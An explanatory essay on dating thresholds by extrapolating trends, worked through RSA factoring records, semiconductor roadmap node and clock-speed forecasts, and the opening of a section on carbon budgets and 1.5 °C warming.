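# Using smooth trends to date known thresholds: semiconductor roadmaps, carbon budgets, aviation and AI

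## How a trend is turned into a date

To extrapolate a trend, forecasters fit a curve to past measurements of a quantity and extend it into the future. They often use the curve to estimate how large the quantity will be in a given year, but they can also choose a level and find the year in which the curve reaches it. Chip makers have dated future generations of chips this way, climate scientists have estimated when warming will reach 1.5 °C, and AI researchers now estimate when models will be able to complete tasks of a given length.

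The trend quantity is the thing being measured. A threshold is a level that somebody named before the quantity reached it, and the crossing date is the date on which the quantity reaches that level. Some thresholds are events tied to a level, such as a chess program beating the world champion once its playing strength is high enough. These are harder to date because the forecaster has to be right about both the trend and the level at which the event will happen.

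### The arithmetic

Suppose the trend quantity stands at X0 at time t0, and the threshold is X*. If the quantity rises by a fixed amount r each year, the crossing date is

t* = t0 + (X* − X0)/r

which is just the distance left divided by the speed. Many technological quantities grow by a fixed percentage instead. With a continuous growth rate g, the quantity at time t is X0·e^(g(t − t0)), and setting this equal to X* gives

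t* = t0 + ln(X*/X0)/g

The doubling time is ln 2/g, or about 0.69/g, and the wait is the number of doublings left multiplied by the doubling time. A quantity that doubles every two years needs three doublings, or six years, to grow eightfold. The same formula applies to a falling quantity such as a price, but g is negative.

Errors carry over in two quite different ways. If the forecaster misplaces the threshold by a factor k, the date moves by ln(k)/g, however near or far the crossing is. With a two-year doubling time, a threshold wrong by a factor of two costs two years and one wrong by a factor of ten costs about six and a half. If the quantity doubled every four months, the same factor of ten would cost only 13 months. Fast exponential trends therefore tolerate vague thresholds surprisingly well. (A mistake in the starting level X0 has the same effect.)

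An error in the growth rate shifts the estimated date more when the crossing is further off, because the whole wait scales with 1/g. If the true rate is 20% below the estimate, the wait is 25% longer, so six years become seven and a half, and twenty become twenty-five. Neither formula corrects for a curve of the wrong shape. Someone who fits an exponential to the early part of an S-shaped curve may pick a threshold above the curve's ceiling, which the trend will never cross.

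### A worked case: factoring records

RSA, an encryption system from 1977, relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. Researchers test that difficulty by factoring ever larger numbers. The trend here is the size of the largest "general" number factored, meaning one with no special form that makes the job easier. Brent (2000), in *Recent Progress and Prospects for Integer Factorisation Algorithms*, plotted its growth from 20 decimal digits in 1964 to 155 digits, or 512 bits, in August 1999.

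Digits against years do not make a straight line, and Brent had a theoretical reason for choosing a scale on which they should. The best known algorithm for large general numbers on ordinary computers is the number field sieve. Its running time for a number N grows roughly as exp(c·(ln N)^(1/3)·(ln ln N)^(2/3)), and ln N is proportional to the number of digits D. If computing power grows exponentially, as Moore's law has it, then the logarithm of the affordable work rises in a straight line with the calendar, and D^(1/3)·(ln D)^(2/3) should do so too. Brent treated the second factor as a constant and fitted

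Y = 13.24·D^(1/3) + 1928.6

where Y is the year. This is the straight-line formula again, with D^(1/3) as the trend quantity. A 1,024-bit number has 309 digits, the cube root of 309 is 6.761, and the line gives 2018.1. Brent printed 2018 as the date, "for what it is worth". He printed no date for 768 bits, but the same sum for 232 digits gives 2009.95, which is the middle of December 2009. According to LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records*, a list that a French computer science laboratory maintains, Kleinjung and colleagues factored the 768-bit challenge number on 12 December 2009.

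The neighbouring records show that a match to within days is luck. The names in the table are a little confusing because the number after "RSA" may count either digits or bits, as Cook notes in *New RSA number factored*.

| Number | Digits | Date on Brent's line | Actual date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-576 | 174 | mid-2002 | December 2003 | 1.4 years late |
| RSA-200 | 200 | January 2006 | May 2005 | 0.7 years early |
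| RSA-768 | 232 | December 2009 | December 2009 | none |
| RSA-240 | 240 | late 2010 | December 2019 | 9 years late |
| RSA-250 | 250 | January 2012 | February 2020 | 8 years late |
| RSA-260 | 260 | early 2013 | September 2026 | 13.6 years late |
| RSA-896 | 270 | early 2014 | September 2026 | about 12.5 years late |
| any 1,024-bit number | 309 | early 2018 | none by November 2026 | over 8 years late |

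The 896-bit entry is the latest record and the least documented. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People,” Germany* (2026) attributes it to Steve Weis, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude and up to 2,048 graphics chips. CoinGape's *Anthropic's Claude-Found Cryptography Breakthrough Won't Affect RSA, Says Nadim Kobeissi* also mentions it. Both articles do so only in passing, while covering a rumour that an AI laboratory had broken 2,048-bit RSA, which Business Standard's *Explained* called unverified.

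So the line worked for a decade and then failed badly. Brent's simplification of the formula had little effect, since restoring the factor he dropped and drawing the line through his first and last records moves the 1,024-bit date by only about two years. A better explanation is his own estimate that faster hardware alone would add three to four digits a year, while the historical line implied six to seven. Better algorithms made up the difference, and he thought such improvements were unlikely to be repeated. The cube root applies to the number field sieve, but most of the points on his graph came from older methods, and the 1994 record was still set with the quadratic sieve. The slope therefore included several changes of algorithm that the stated theory did not cover. *Smooth Subsum Search* (2023) likewise attributes recent records mostly to better implementations and hardware, and reports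 little progress in new practical techniques.

This explanation is incomplete, though. From August 1999 to RSA-260 the record grew by 3.9 digits a year on average, close to Brent's hardware-only figure, but it grew by 7.5 a year up to the end of 2009 and by 1.7 a year afterwards. The later pace is well below what hardware alone should have allowed. Effort seems to explain the difference. *Architecture of a Quantum Multicomputer Optimized for Shor's Factoring Algorithm*, a 2006 thesis, argued that moderately large jumps in the record depended mainly on committing resources. Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* reported that by the time of the 768-bit record, the company RSA had ended its factoring challenge, which had offered prizes of up to $200,000, on the grounds that the field no longer needed it.

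RSA-260 fits this explanation. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, says in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation. At Brent's 18-month doubling time, that corresponds to about two and a half years, yet the RSA-250 record stood for six and a half. Eric Lu of the AI start-up Cognition then factored RSA-260 with the known algorithm. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* puts the work at about 4,900 days of graphics-chip time, worth some $414,000, with the main computation finished in around two weeks. AI coding agents helped Lu move the heavy steps onto graphics chips, and he estimated that the most expensive of these steps became about ten times cheaper.

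The 1,024-bit threshold is much further off. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) reports that RSA-250 took 2,700 core-years (years of work by one processor core). For a 1,024-bit key, Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) gives an estimate of 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years. Cores differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a 1,024-bit key needs 185 to 370 times as much work. By the rule for misplaced thresholds, the twofold uncertainty in that estimate makes the date uncertain by exactly one doubling time of affordable computation.

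### How well extrapolation does in general

One trend line that worked and then failed is weak evidence about the method. A fairer test is a hindcast, in which the forecaster uses only the data up to some past date and scores the forecast on what followed. Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer, Quan Bui and Jessika Trancik ran such a test in 2013 on 62 technologies, comparing laws of falling cost. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, while under Wright's law it falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their finding that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's close behind, and that the square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly with the horizon, typically by 2.5% a year. The error itself therefore grew faster than linearly.

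A later hindcast, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly more accurate than Moore's. The two laws mostly erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them is weak confirmation of a forecast. Moore's law is also more practical for dating, because Wright's law yields a date only when combined with a forecast of production.

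Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how wide the error around such a forecast should be. They let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost and described it as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. In a fit like Brent's, each point scatters around a fixed line, so a bad year doesn't affect later ones. In a random walk the shocks accumulate, so the forecast starts from the latest value rather than from the fitted line. A forecaster who restarted Brent's slope from RSA-250 in February 2020 would have dated the 1,024-bit factorisation to the spring of 2026. That date has also passed without the factorisation, so progress had fallen short of Brent's line in slope as well as level.

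If the forecaster estimates μ and K from m past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the bracket comes from the accumulating shocks, and τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated slope. The two terms are equal when τ = m, when the forecast covers as long a period as the data. Beyond that point, the slope error is the larger term. The fraction in front matters only when m is small.

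Farmer and Lafond tested this on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They stood at each feasible past year, fitted the five latest changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which made 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large, apparently because good and bad years tend to follow one another. They allowed for this with a correlation parameter θ, for which 0.63 gave the best match. The variance of the forecast becomes K²·A*/(1 + θ²), where

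A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)·(τ + τ²/m)

Dividing the standard deviation by the size of the yearly drift converts it from log cost into time:

spread in years ≈ (K/|μ|)·√(A*/(1 + θ²))

For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes ending in 2013, with drift μ = −0.10 and noise K = 0.15. If the threshold is a quarter of the 2013 price, the central crossing date is ln 4/0.10, or 13.9, years after 2013, which is about 2027, with a spread of nine years either way. Transistor costs, with μ = −0.50 and K = 0.24, take about the same time to fall a thousandfold, but with a spread of under three years. The precision of the date therefore depends on the noise relative to the drift. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 + 0.76·|μ|, so faster trends tend to give tighter dates, but the gain levels off.

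The symmetrical spread is itself a simplification, and a flattering one. Worked through year by year, the solar model gives one chance in six that the price is at or below a quarter of its 2013 level in 2021, an even chance in 2027, and five chances in six only in about 2042. The late tail is long because the error in the slope keeps growing while the forecaster waits. (A noisy price can also touch the threshold early and rise again, so the first crossing may come sooner than these figures suggest.)

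Real errors may be even larger. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over their full histories, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Someone forecasting halfway through those histories would not have known to drop these technologies.

Newer evidence is mixed. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a test that fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. Every count from the next four years fell inside the predicted range, but four years is a short horizon for such a regular series. The review also covers a 2021 comparison of expert judgement, Moore's law and Wright's law for six energy technologies, in which all the methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred. Farmer and Lafond had found a slight tendency to predict faster reductions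 than occurred at horizons beyond 11 years. Because the errors run in both directions, it is hard to correct a date by adding a standard allowance for delay.

### Judging a dated forecast

Hindcasts don't capture how people respond to published forecasts. A self-fulfilling forecast helps bring about what it predicts, as when an industry adopts a projected date as its timetable. A forecast can also be self-defeating and help prevent what it predicts, as when a warning leads to precautions that keep the threshold from being crossed. Both effects make forecasts harder to score, because an accurate date may reflect coordination that the forecast produced, and a missed one may be the result its author wanted. Factoring forecasts may be mildly self-defeating. Researchers use factoring records to recommend key lengths, and current practice is to use RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits. Once users have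 moved to longer keys, there is less reason to pay for breaking a 1,024-bit one.

A dated forecast can be judged by whether the date was right, whether it was right for the stated reason, and whether the forecaster fixed the threshold beforehand. Brent's line shows why the date alone is not enough. Its date for 768 bits was very accurate, but the reason held only in part, because much of the slope came from changes of algorithm, whereas the 768-bit team used the same number field sieve that had set the 1999 record. An early check did not expose this weakness. The 2006 thesis cited an estimate from 2000 with the same two dates, 2010 for 768 bits and 2018 for 1,024, and concluded that progress was on track for both.

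The threshold was a good one because Brent named 1,024 bits eighteen years ahead, and anyone can verify a factorisation by multiplying two numbers together, which leaves no room to dispute whether the threshold was crossed. Even a forecast that seems accurate is difficult to score if someone has to judge whether the threshold was crossed, or can redefine it as the date approaches.

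## Chip generations and clock speeds on the semiconductor roadmap

Brent's factoring line depended on Moore's law, which itself began as a forecast with a date attached. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, considered how many components a chip should hold to minimise the cost of each component. That number had roughly doubled every year, and he expected it to keep doing so for at least ten years. Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* quotes the passage and summarises the revision Moore presented when the ten years were up.

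By 1975 complexity had grown about 65,000-fold since the first planar circuit, a single transistor from 1959. That is 16 doublings in 16 years, so the forecast had held. Moore attributed a factor of 640 to larger chips and finer structures, and a factor of 100 to better circuit and device design. He thought better design could add only about another factor of four, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years.

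The arithmetic supports him. A factor of 640 is 9.3 doublings, so larger chips and finer structures alone would have doubled complexity about every 1.7 years. Moore had excluded from his slope the part he expected to run out, whereas Brent extended his whole slope. Moore's revision held up well against the transistor counts in Kyu's study. Intel's 80386 had 275,000 transistors in October 1985, the Pentium had 3.1 million in March 1993, and a processor of May 2004 had 140 million, which gives doubling times of 2.1 and 2.0 years over the two intervals.

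### How the roadmap worked

Moore's law projects the number of components on a chip but doesn't specify the machines and materials needed to make them. A chip factory combines equipment from many suppliers, and production of a new generation can start only when all of it is ready. Spencer and Seidel describe in *International Technology Roadmaps* how US companies tried to coordinate these preparations. Both men worked at SEMATECH, a consortium formed in 1987, when US chip makers were losing ground to Japan. SEMATECH drew up the first semiconductor roadmaps at its planning workshops.

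In April 1991 industry and government representatives examined a crash programme, MicroTech 2000, which aimed to reach a manufacturing process of 0.12 micrometres (µm), or 120 nanometres (nm), by 2000, about one generation ahead of expectations. The industry accepted that it could go faster but questioned whether the extra speed would be profitable. The work passed to the US trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose technology committee Moore headed. In November 1992 about 200 people met in Irving, Texas, to agree on what the next five generations would need, up to 2007. They worked in 11 groups on subjects such as lithography (printing the pattern on the chip), wiring and packaging. The 1994 edition of the roadmap had eight groups and extended the schedule to 2010.

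After another US edition in 1997, the association invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join. The international roadmap, or ITRS, came out in full every other year from 1999 to 2015 at the latest, with updates in between. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) drew on 839 volunteer experts, about half of them from chip makers and most of the others from equipment suppliers, universities and research institutes.

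Each roadmap started from the historical trend. The 1994 committee assumed that complexity would increase fourfold every three years for another 15 years. Many experts objected, but the participants could not agree on how to model a slowdown, so they kept the trend. This meant shrinking the smallest features to roughly 0.7 of their previous size every three years, which halves the area of each component. In 2001, the coordinating committee still filled in the summary table before the specialists wrote their chapters. It based the figures partly on the business case for keeping up the historical pace and used them to offset the specialists' caution.

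The specialists then worked out what each generation would require, from the thickness of an insulating layer to the number of defects per square metre, and coloured the cells of their tables. White meant manufacturers had a solution and were optimising it, yellow meant they knew of one, and red meant nobody knew of a manufacturable solution. The industry called the red region the Red Brick Wall. Red cells included both values that the contributors expected to reach eventually, perhaps late, and values they expected never to reach, so a red date is hard to score as a forecast.

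### The dates and what happened

The 1994 dates in the table below come from Spencer and Seidel. The actual years come from the 2001 ITRS down to 0.13 µm, and from Kyu's dates for processors after that. These later rows use the manufacturers' process names, which had begun to diverge from physical dimensions.

| Process node | 1994 roadmap | 2001 edition | Actual | Lead over 1994 date | Lead over 2001 date |
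|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 µm | 1998 | already reached | 1997 | 1 year | – |
| 0.18 µm | 2001 | already reached | 1999 | 2 years | – |
| 0.13 µm | 2004 | 2001 | 2001 | 3 years | none |
| 0.10 µm (became 90 nm) | 2007 | 2004 | May 2004 | 3 years | none |
| 0.07 µm (became 65 nm) | 2010 | 2007 | January 2006 | 4 years | 1 year |
| 45 nm | – | 2010 | November 2008 | – | 2 years |
| 32 nm | – | 2013 | March 2010 | – | 3 years |
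| 22 nm | – | 2016 | April 2012 | – | 4 years |

The dating rules differ a little. The 1994 dates refer to the first shipment of a memory chip. The 2001 edition counted a node as reached when one manufacturer shipped 10,000 chips a month and a second company started production within three months. First shipments come before volume production, so the early rows may understate the lead. Kyu's dates are also somewhat late, since Intel sold its first 45 nm processors in November 2007, a year before the date in the table.

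The industry's lead over the roadmap grows by about a year per generation because the roadmap assumed too slow a pace. The 1994 committee allowed three years for each generation, but from 1995 the industry took two. Features therefore shrank 1.5 times as fast as forecast, and the wait for 0.13 µm fell from nine years to six. By 2001 the roadmap's contributors had seen three two-year cycles in a row and discussed adopting that pace for the long term. They still went back to three years, and the same error built up again.

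The MicroTech 2000 plan came closer to the actual dates than the roadmaps that replaced it. It scheduled 0.25 µm for 1996, 0.18 µm for 1998 and 0.12 µm for 2000, each a year before the industry reached that node or its nearest equivalent. Since the plan aimed at engineering samples and early production, a gap of about a year before full production is to be expected. The industry's doubts about the economics of going faster proved misplaced, at least for the leading companies.

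Forecasts of harder quantities changed more between editions. Kyu traces the planned area of a memory cell. In 2001 the contributors gave 0.0041 µm² for 2013, a red entry twelve years ahead. They relaxed the 2013 figure to 0.0061 in the editions of 2003 to 2007, tightened it to 0.0031 in the 2011 edition, and gave 0.0047 in the 2013 edition. At the rate of shrinkage assumed in 2001, the difference between 0.0041 and 0.0047 amounts to less than five months. The forecast made twelve years ahead was therefore more accurate than the one made two years ahead, and some of its accuracy must be luck. The next value in the 2001 table, 0.0019 for 2016, was less accurate, as the 2017 roadmap put it in 2019.

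### Why the industry ran early, and whether the forecast fulfilled itself

Part of the explanation is that a shared date let suppliers prepare at the same time. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2011) describes suppliers delivering trial versions of their tools and materials two to three years before production starts. Research has to begin much earlier. *The Gargini Roadmap for Semiconductors* (McLellan, 2017) reports a talk by Paolo Gargini of Intel, who chaired the international roadmap. Gargini estimated that a technology takes ten years of laboratory research, and that manufacturers and equipment makers then need about five years to bring it to market. Spending more on people and machines could hardly shorten this sequence. Researchers could use a list of problems due in 15 years to decide when to start.

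Chip makers competing to lead the industry treated the roadmap's summary figures as targets to beat rather than a schedule to keep. The 2001 ITRS complained that this quickly made parts of the roadmap obsolete. Publishing a date therefore helped make it wrong, but the roadmap may still have been self-fulfilling in a weaker sense, if it helped the industry keep shrinking chips at all.

The 2011 ITRS accepted the label "self-fulfilling prophecy" "to a certain extent", because companies had measured one another against the roadmap and it had spurred research. Kyu's transistor counts offer a rough check on the size of this effect. The doubling time was 2.1 years in the period that ended just after the first roadmap meeting and 2.0 years in the following decade. If the roadmap had caused the trend, the doubling time should have changed more after it was introduced.

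A defender of the roadmap can reply that the trend would have slowed without it. The sponsors of the 1994 edition feared such a slowdown. The cost of a chip factory was doubling about every four years, and it reached $14 billion in 2015. Nobody can observe the same industry without a roadmap, so transistor counts can't show whether the roadmap prevented a slowdown. Kyu looked for the effect but reached only a qualitative judgement that the roadmaps guided decisions, though they contained no funding plans and took no account of how markets behave.

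The same documents provide stronger evidence. If publishing a date were enough for this group of experts to ensure it was met, their dates for new machines and clock speeds should have been met, as their dates for feature sizes were.

### Machines that missed their dates

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints with light of a much shorter wavelength than earlier machines, so it can draw finer lines in a single exposure. In 2011 the ITRS lithography group expected EUV to be used in production for memory in 2013 and for processors in 2015. Samsung announced in October 2018 that it had started producing logic chips with EUV, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC followed in 2019. EUV memory chips arrived in 2020. The forecasts were three to four years early for processors and seven years early for memory.

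Feature sizes kept shrinking during the delay because manufacturers exposed the same layer several times with the older light, which was expensive. In a model in the 2011 edition, the number of masks (the templates for each exposure) needed for a processor peaked at 65 if EUV arrived in 2015 and at nearly 80 if it slipped to 2017. Lithography forecasts had been wrong in the same direction before. Spencer and Seidel recount that SEMATECH's planners listed X-ray printing as an option for 0.35 µm chips in 1987 and 1988, but by 1994 the industry had decided to extend an existing optical method instead.

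No chip maker has put 450 mm wafers into production. A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once, and a larger disc should lower the cost of each chip. The 1992 roadmap allowed for wafers of up to 400 mm from 1998, but the industry chose 300 mm and adopted it around 2001 to 2003. The 2001 edition projected 450 mm wafers for 2013. In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC announced a pilot line for 2012, and the 2011 edition projected volume production in 2015 or 2016. By then five companies, including those three, had formed a consortium to invest $4.4 billion in the larger wafers. It closed after about five years.

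The planned move to a larger wafer is the clearest evidence against a strong claim that roadmap dates are self-fulfilling. The date had the backing of the roadmap, the largest manufacturers and a large budget, but equipment makers would have had to redesign nearly all their machines for a handful of customers. A larger wafer required everyone to take the same expensive step, whereas features could be shrunk in several ways, so the failure of one mattered less.

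Intel's 10 nm process shows a similar weakness for a single company. Intel first planned 10 nm processors for 2016. In 2015 it postponed them to the second half of 2017, and it shipped them in volume in 2019. Intel attributed the delays to an unusually large planned increase in density and to the repeated exposures it needed without EUV. TSMC had a process of comparable density, which it called "7 nm", in volume production in 2018. A forecast of when the first manufacturer would reach that density would have been off by less than a forecast for Intel.

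### When node names stopped being measurements

In 2001 a node was still defined by the half-pitch of DRAM, a computer's standard working memory. Half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines in the densest regular pattern. Even then, the label described only one dimension of one type of chip. In the year of the 130 nm node, processors had a half-pitch of 150 nm and a finished gate length (the distance current crosses inside a transistor) of 65 nm.

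Rounding alone could change the date of a milestone. Before rounding, the shrinkage from 350 nm in 1995 gives 87.5 nm in 2004 and 61.9 nm in 2007, which the 2001 ITRS rounded to 90 and 65 nm. Some regions kept an older series of 100, 70, 50 and 35 nm, whose milestones fell a year earlier on the same curve.

The 2011 ITRS no longer used the term "technology node". It explained that press releases were announcing faster nodes, often without defining their criteria, and that different dimensions now shrank at different rates. Dimensions also varied by product. For 2011, the edition listed 22 nm for flash memory, 36 nm for DRAM and 38 nm for processor wiring.

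These figures change the verdict on the 2001 edition. Its three-year cycle put half-pitch at 45 nm in 2010 and 32 nm in 2013. Interpolating between the two gives 38 nm in mid-2011 and 36 nm at the start of 2012, so by this measure the industry was only six months to a year early. By name it was three years early at 32 nm and four at 22 nm. Manufacturers were selling "22 nm" processors in 2012, a year for which the 2011 edition listed a processor half-pitch of 32 nm. The committee's much-criticised return to a three-year cycle was close to right for the quantity it had actually defined, and most of the later leads in the table above belong to the names. (The 2011 figures are the committee's own values for that year, not independent measurements.)

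McLellan observes that a transistor gate was one micrometre across in a 1 µm process, but nothing in a 10 nm process measures 10 nm. The names still have some basis, because new materials and three-dimensional transistors brought some of the gains that shrinking used to bring. The industry calls this equivalent scaling. But a manufacturer can now meet a node date without reaching any particular dimension.

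The number in a chip generation's name is now much smaller than the chip's half-pitch. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), the successor to the ITRS, equates the "5 nm" generation with a half-pitch of about 18 nm. TSMC began volume production of 5 nm chips in 2020. The 2011 ITRS projected that processor half-pitch would pass 18 nm between 2016 and 2017 and reach 6 nm in 2026. TSMC's chips were therefore at least six years ahead of the roadmap by name, but three to four years behind it by half-pitch.

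### Clock speed

The summary tables also contained clock speeds, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. The long-range figures were wrong by a factor of about six. The reasoning behind them went back to 1974, when Robert Dennard of IBM and colleagues explained why smaller transistors should also be faster. Suppose engineers divide every dimension and the voltage by κ, so that the electric fields inside the transistor stay the same. Kyu reproduces the rules that follow, and the right-hand column shows the results for one generation.

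| Quantity | Change | With κ = √2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width and insulator thickness | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Voltage V, current I and capacitance C | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Switching delay, V·C/I | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Power per circuit, V·I | 1/κ² | 0.5 |
| Circuits per unit area | κ² | 2 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1 |

Each generation thus doubled the number of transistors and made them 1.4 times as fast, and the chip ran no hotter. This required the voltage to fall with each generation. Switching power is proportional to C·V²·f, where C is capacitance, V is voltage and f is clock frequency. If C falls and f rises by a factor of κ (about 1.4) while V stays the same, each transistor uses as much power as before. Since the same area now holds twice as many transistors, the heat per unit area doubles with every generation.

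Supply voltage stopped falling on schedule because of leakage, the small current that a transistor passes even when it is off. To keep a transistor fast at a lower supply voltage, designers also have to lower the voltage at which it turns on, and each reduction of 60 to 100 millivolts multiplies the leakage by about ten at room temperature. Across hundreds of millions of transistors, this wastes a significant amount of power. Dennard and his colleagues had pointed out in 1974 that leakage would not scale down with the transistor.

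Current also leaked through the insulating layer under the gate, which had become so thin that electrons tunnelled across it. Manufacturers solved this problem with a new material, hafnium oxide. According to McLellan, about 3 nm of it could replace a conventional layer that would have had to shrink to 1 nm. The off-state current had no comparable fix, and Gargini dates the end of Dennard's regime to 2003. Moore's law survived because it concerns the number of transistors, not their speed. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on a chip.

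The forecasts for the fastest on-chip clock, in gigahertz, changed as follows. The 2001 figures come from that year's ITRS. The 2011 ITRS prints its new figures beside the trend they replaced.

| Year | 2001 edition | Trend adopted in 2007 | 2011 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 4.0 | – | – |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 4.7 | – |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
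| 2024 | – | 16.6 | 6.2 |

The 2001 forecast was close for about three years. It predicted 3.1 GHz for 2003 and 4.0 GHz for 2004, and Intel's fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.2 GHz and 3.8 GHz in those years. Intel then cancelled a 4 GHz version. In 2016, the company's fastest desktop processors ran at about 4.2 GHz and IBM's mainframe processors at about 5 GHz, speeds that the 2001 edition had forecast for 2004 and 2005.

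Clock speeds had been doubling with each generation, but faster transistors accounted for only a factor of 1.4. Designers got the rest by doing less work in each cycle, which allowed shorter cycles. This could not continue, because a usable clock pulse takes six to eight times the delay of a basic logic gate. The 2001 figures allow for this limit, rising by 32% a year up to 2005 and by 17.5% a year after 2007, which is roughly the rate at which transistors were getting faster. The committee had removed the temporary part of the growth, as Moore had in 1975, but the forecast still failed because the remaining growth ran into the heat limit.

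The clock speeds in the 2001 edition depended on a falling supply voltage. Between 2001 and 2016, the clock was projected to rise 17-fold while the voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.4 volts. If the capacitance switched in each cycle stayed the same, power would rise in proportion to V²·f, by a factor of 2.26. The permitted power for the hottest desktop chips rose by nearly the same factor, 2.22, from 130 to 288 watts. The 29 GHz figure was therefore consistent with the rest of the table, but only at 0.4 volts. At 1 volt, the same chip would have needed about 1,800 watts.

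The roadmap was slow to correct its clock speed forecasts. The 2005 edition still had clock speeds rising by 17% a year through 2022, although they had stalled the year before. The contributors did not treat a chip's total power as a limit on its clock speed until 2007. By then, the cost of cooling and packaging had kept processors to about 120 watts, whereas the 2001 edition had allowed 190 watts for 2007. The 2007 edition cut the growth rate to about 8% a year, starting from 4.7 GHz. The forecast was still too high, and the 2011 edition restarted the series from 3.6 GHz in 2010, with growth of 4% a year.

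The last revision has held up better. The 2011 edition projected 6.2 GHz for 2024, and Intel's Core i9-14900KS, which went on sale in March of that year, can run at that speed. It does so only in short bursts on its best cores, so the match depends partly on which speed one counts.

### Targets or predictions

Participants in the roadmap can defend this record by saying that the figures were targets. The 2001 edition presents them as a challenge, listing what the industry would need to stay on its historical trends, and warns that it would be "a serious mistake" to treat every number as certain to come about. The 2011 ITRS adds that red values were only warnings, and that the roadmap was "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide for research. A target of 29 GHz could be useful even if nobody reached it, as long as it showed engineers which problems stood in the way.

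The answer is fair about the document's purpose. But the foreword to the 2001 edition also says that the roadmap "predicts the main trends" of the industry, and the notes to its tables call the dates current best estimates of when each technology would be introduced. Readers who planned products around those estimates needed them to be roughly right. Anyone who doesn't count a missed clock speed against the roadmap as a forecast also can't count an accurate half-pitch in its favour.

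A fairer reading gives the numbers different weight depending on their colour. The 2011 contributors suggested this when they said forecasters could reasonably use targets for which manufacturers already had a solution or an acceptable workaround. On that reading, the near-term white and yellow cells were forecasts, and the red cells stated what would have to be true for the trend to continue.

### Node dates in 2025 and 2026

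*Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (Gargini, 2023) describes the current roadmap, the IRDS, less cautiously, as "a set of predictions" with a 15-year horizon. The IRDS keeps a physical definition of the node and dates changes in transistor structure as well as dimensions. Gargini puts the introduction of nanosheets, transistors whose gate surrounds a stack of thin silicon layers, at 2024 or 2025 and notes that the ITRS had anticipated them in 2013. Samsung had already started making transistors of this type in 2022, under the name "3 nm".

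The 2021 IRDS tables list the "2 nm" label for 2025, with a tightest metal pitch of 20 nm (a half-pitch of 10 nm). TSMC began volume production of 2 nm chips in the last quarter of 2025, and Intel started production of its 18A process the same year. TSMC planned its next process, A16, for the second half of 2026. The "A" in 18A and A16 stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, but neither process has features of 16 or 18 ångströms.

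Manufacturers now describe a new process by its improvement over their previous one and date it by the start of volume production. TSMC claims that its 2 nm process runs 10 to 15% faster than its 3 nm process at the same power, or uses 25 to 30% less power at the same speed, and has about 15% higher transistor density. On the 2001 roadmap, a full generation doubled transistor density. A 15% increase is about a fifth of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, so counting 2 nm as a full generation on the old trend would overestimate its density by a factor of about 1.7.

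## Carbon budgets and the date of 1.5 °C

The 1.5 °C threshold is a rise in the Earth's average surface temperature above its 1850–1900 level. It still refers to a physical quantity, unlike a chip maker's "2 nm". Thermometer records from before 1850 are too sparse for a good global average, so 1850–1900 stands in for the pre-industrial climate.

The 1.5 °C threshold is a political choice. At the 2015 Paris climate talks, governments agreed to keep warming "well below" 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C (Gulf News, *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline*, 2026). Harm increases with every tenth of a degree, and researchers know of no physical mechanism that starts at exactly 1.5 °C, though some parts of the climate may have tipping points near that level. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the Greenland ice sheet would begin to collapse at around 1.5 °C, but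 their range was 0.8 to 3 °C. A crossing date is therefore the date on which the world misses an agreed limit. Gulf News reports that the United Nations declared in September 2026 that this would happen within years.

### Why warming follows total emissions

CO2 affects the climate for so long that the temperature depends on how much people have emitted in total, and hardly at all on when. The relationship is close to a straight line because two effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne in the atmosphere traps a little less heat than the one before, because CO2 already absorbs much of the radiation at the wavelengths it affects. But as emissions accumulate, the oceans and plants take up a smaller share of each new tonne, so more of it stays in the air.

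Opposing effects also offset each other after emissions stop. The oceans keep absorbing CO2, which lowers the surface temperature. Meanwhile, the deep ocean slowly warms and draws less heat from the surface, which raises the surface temperature. On average, climate models show little further warming or cooling after emissions reach zero, though results vary between models.

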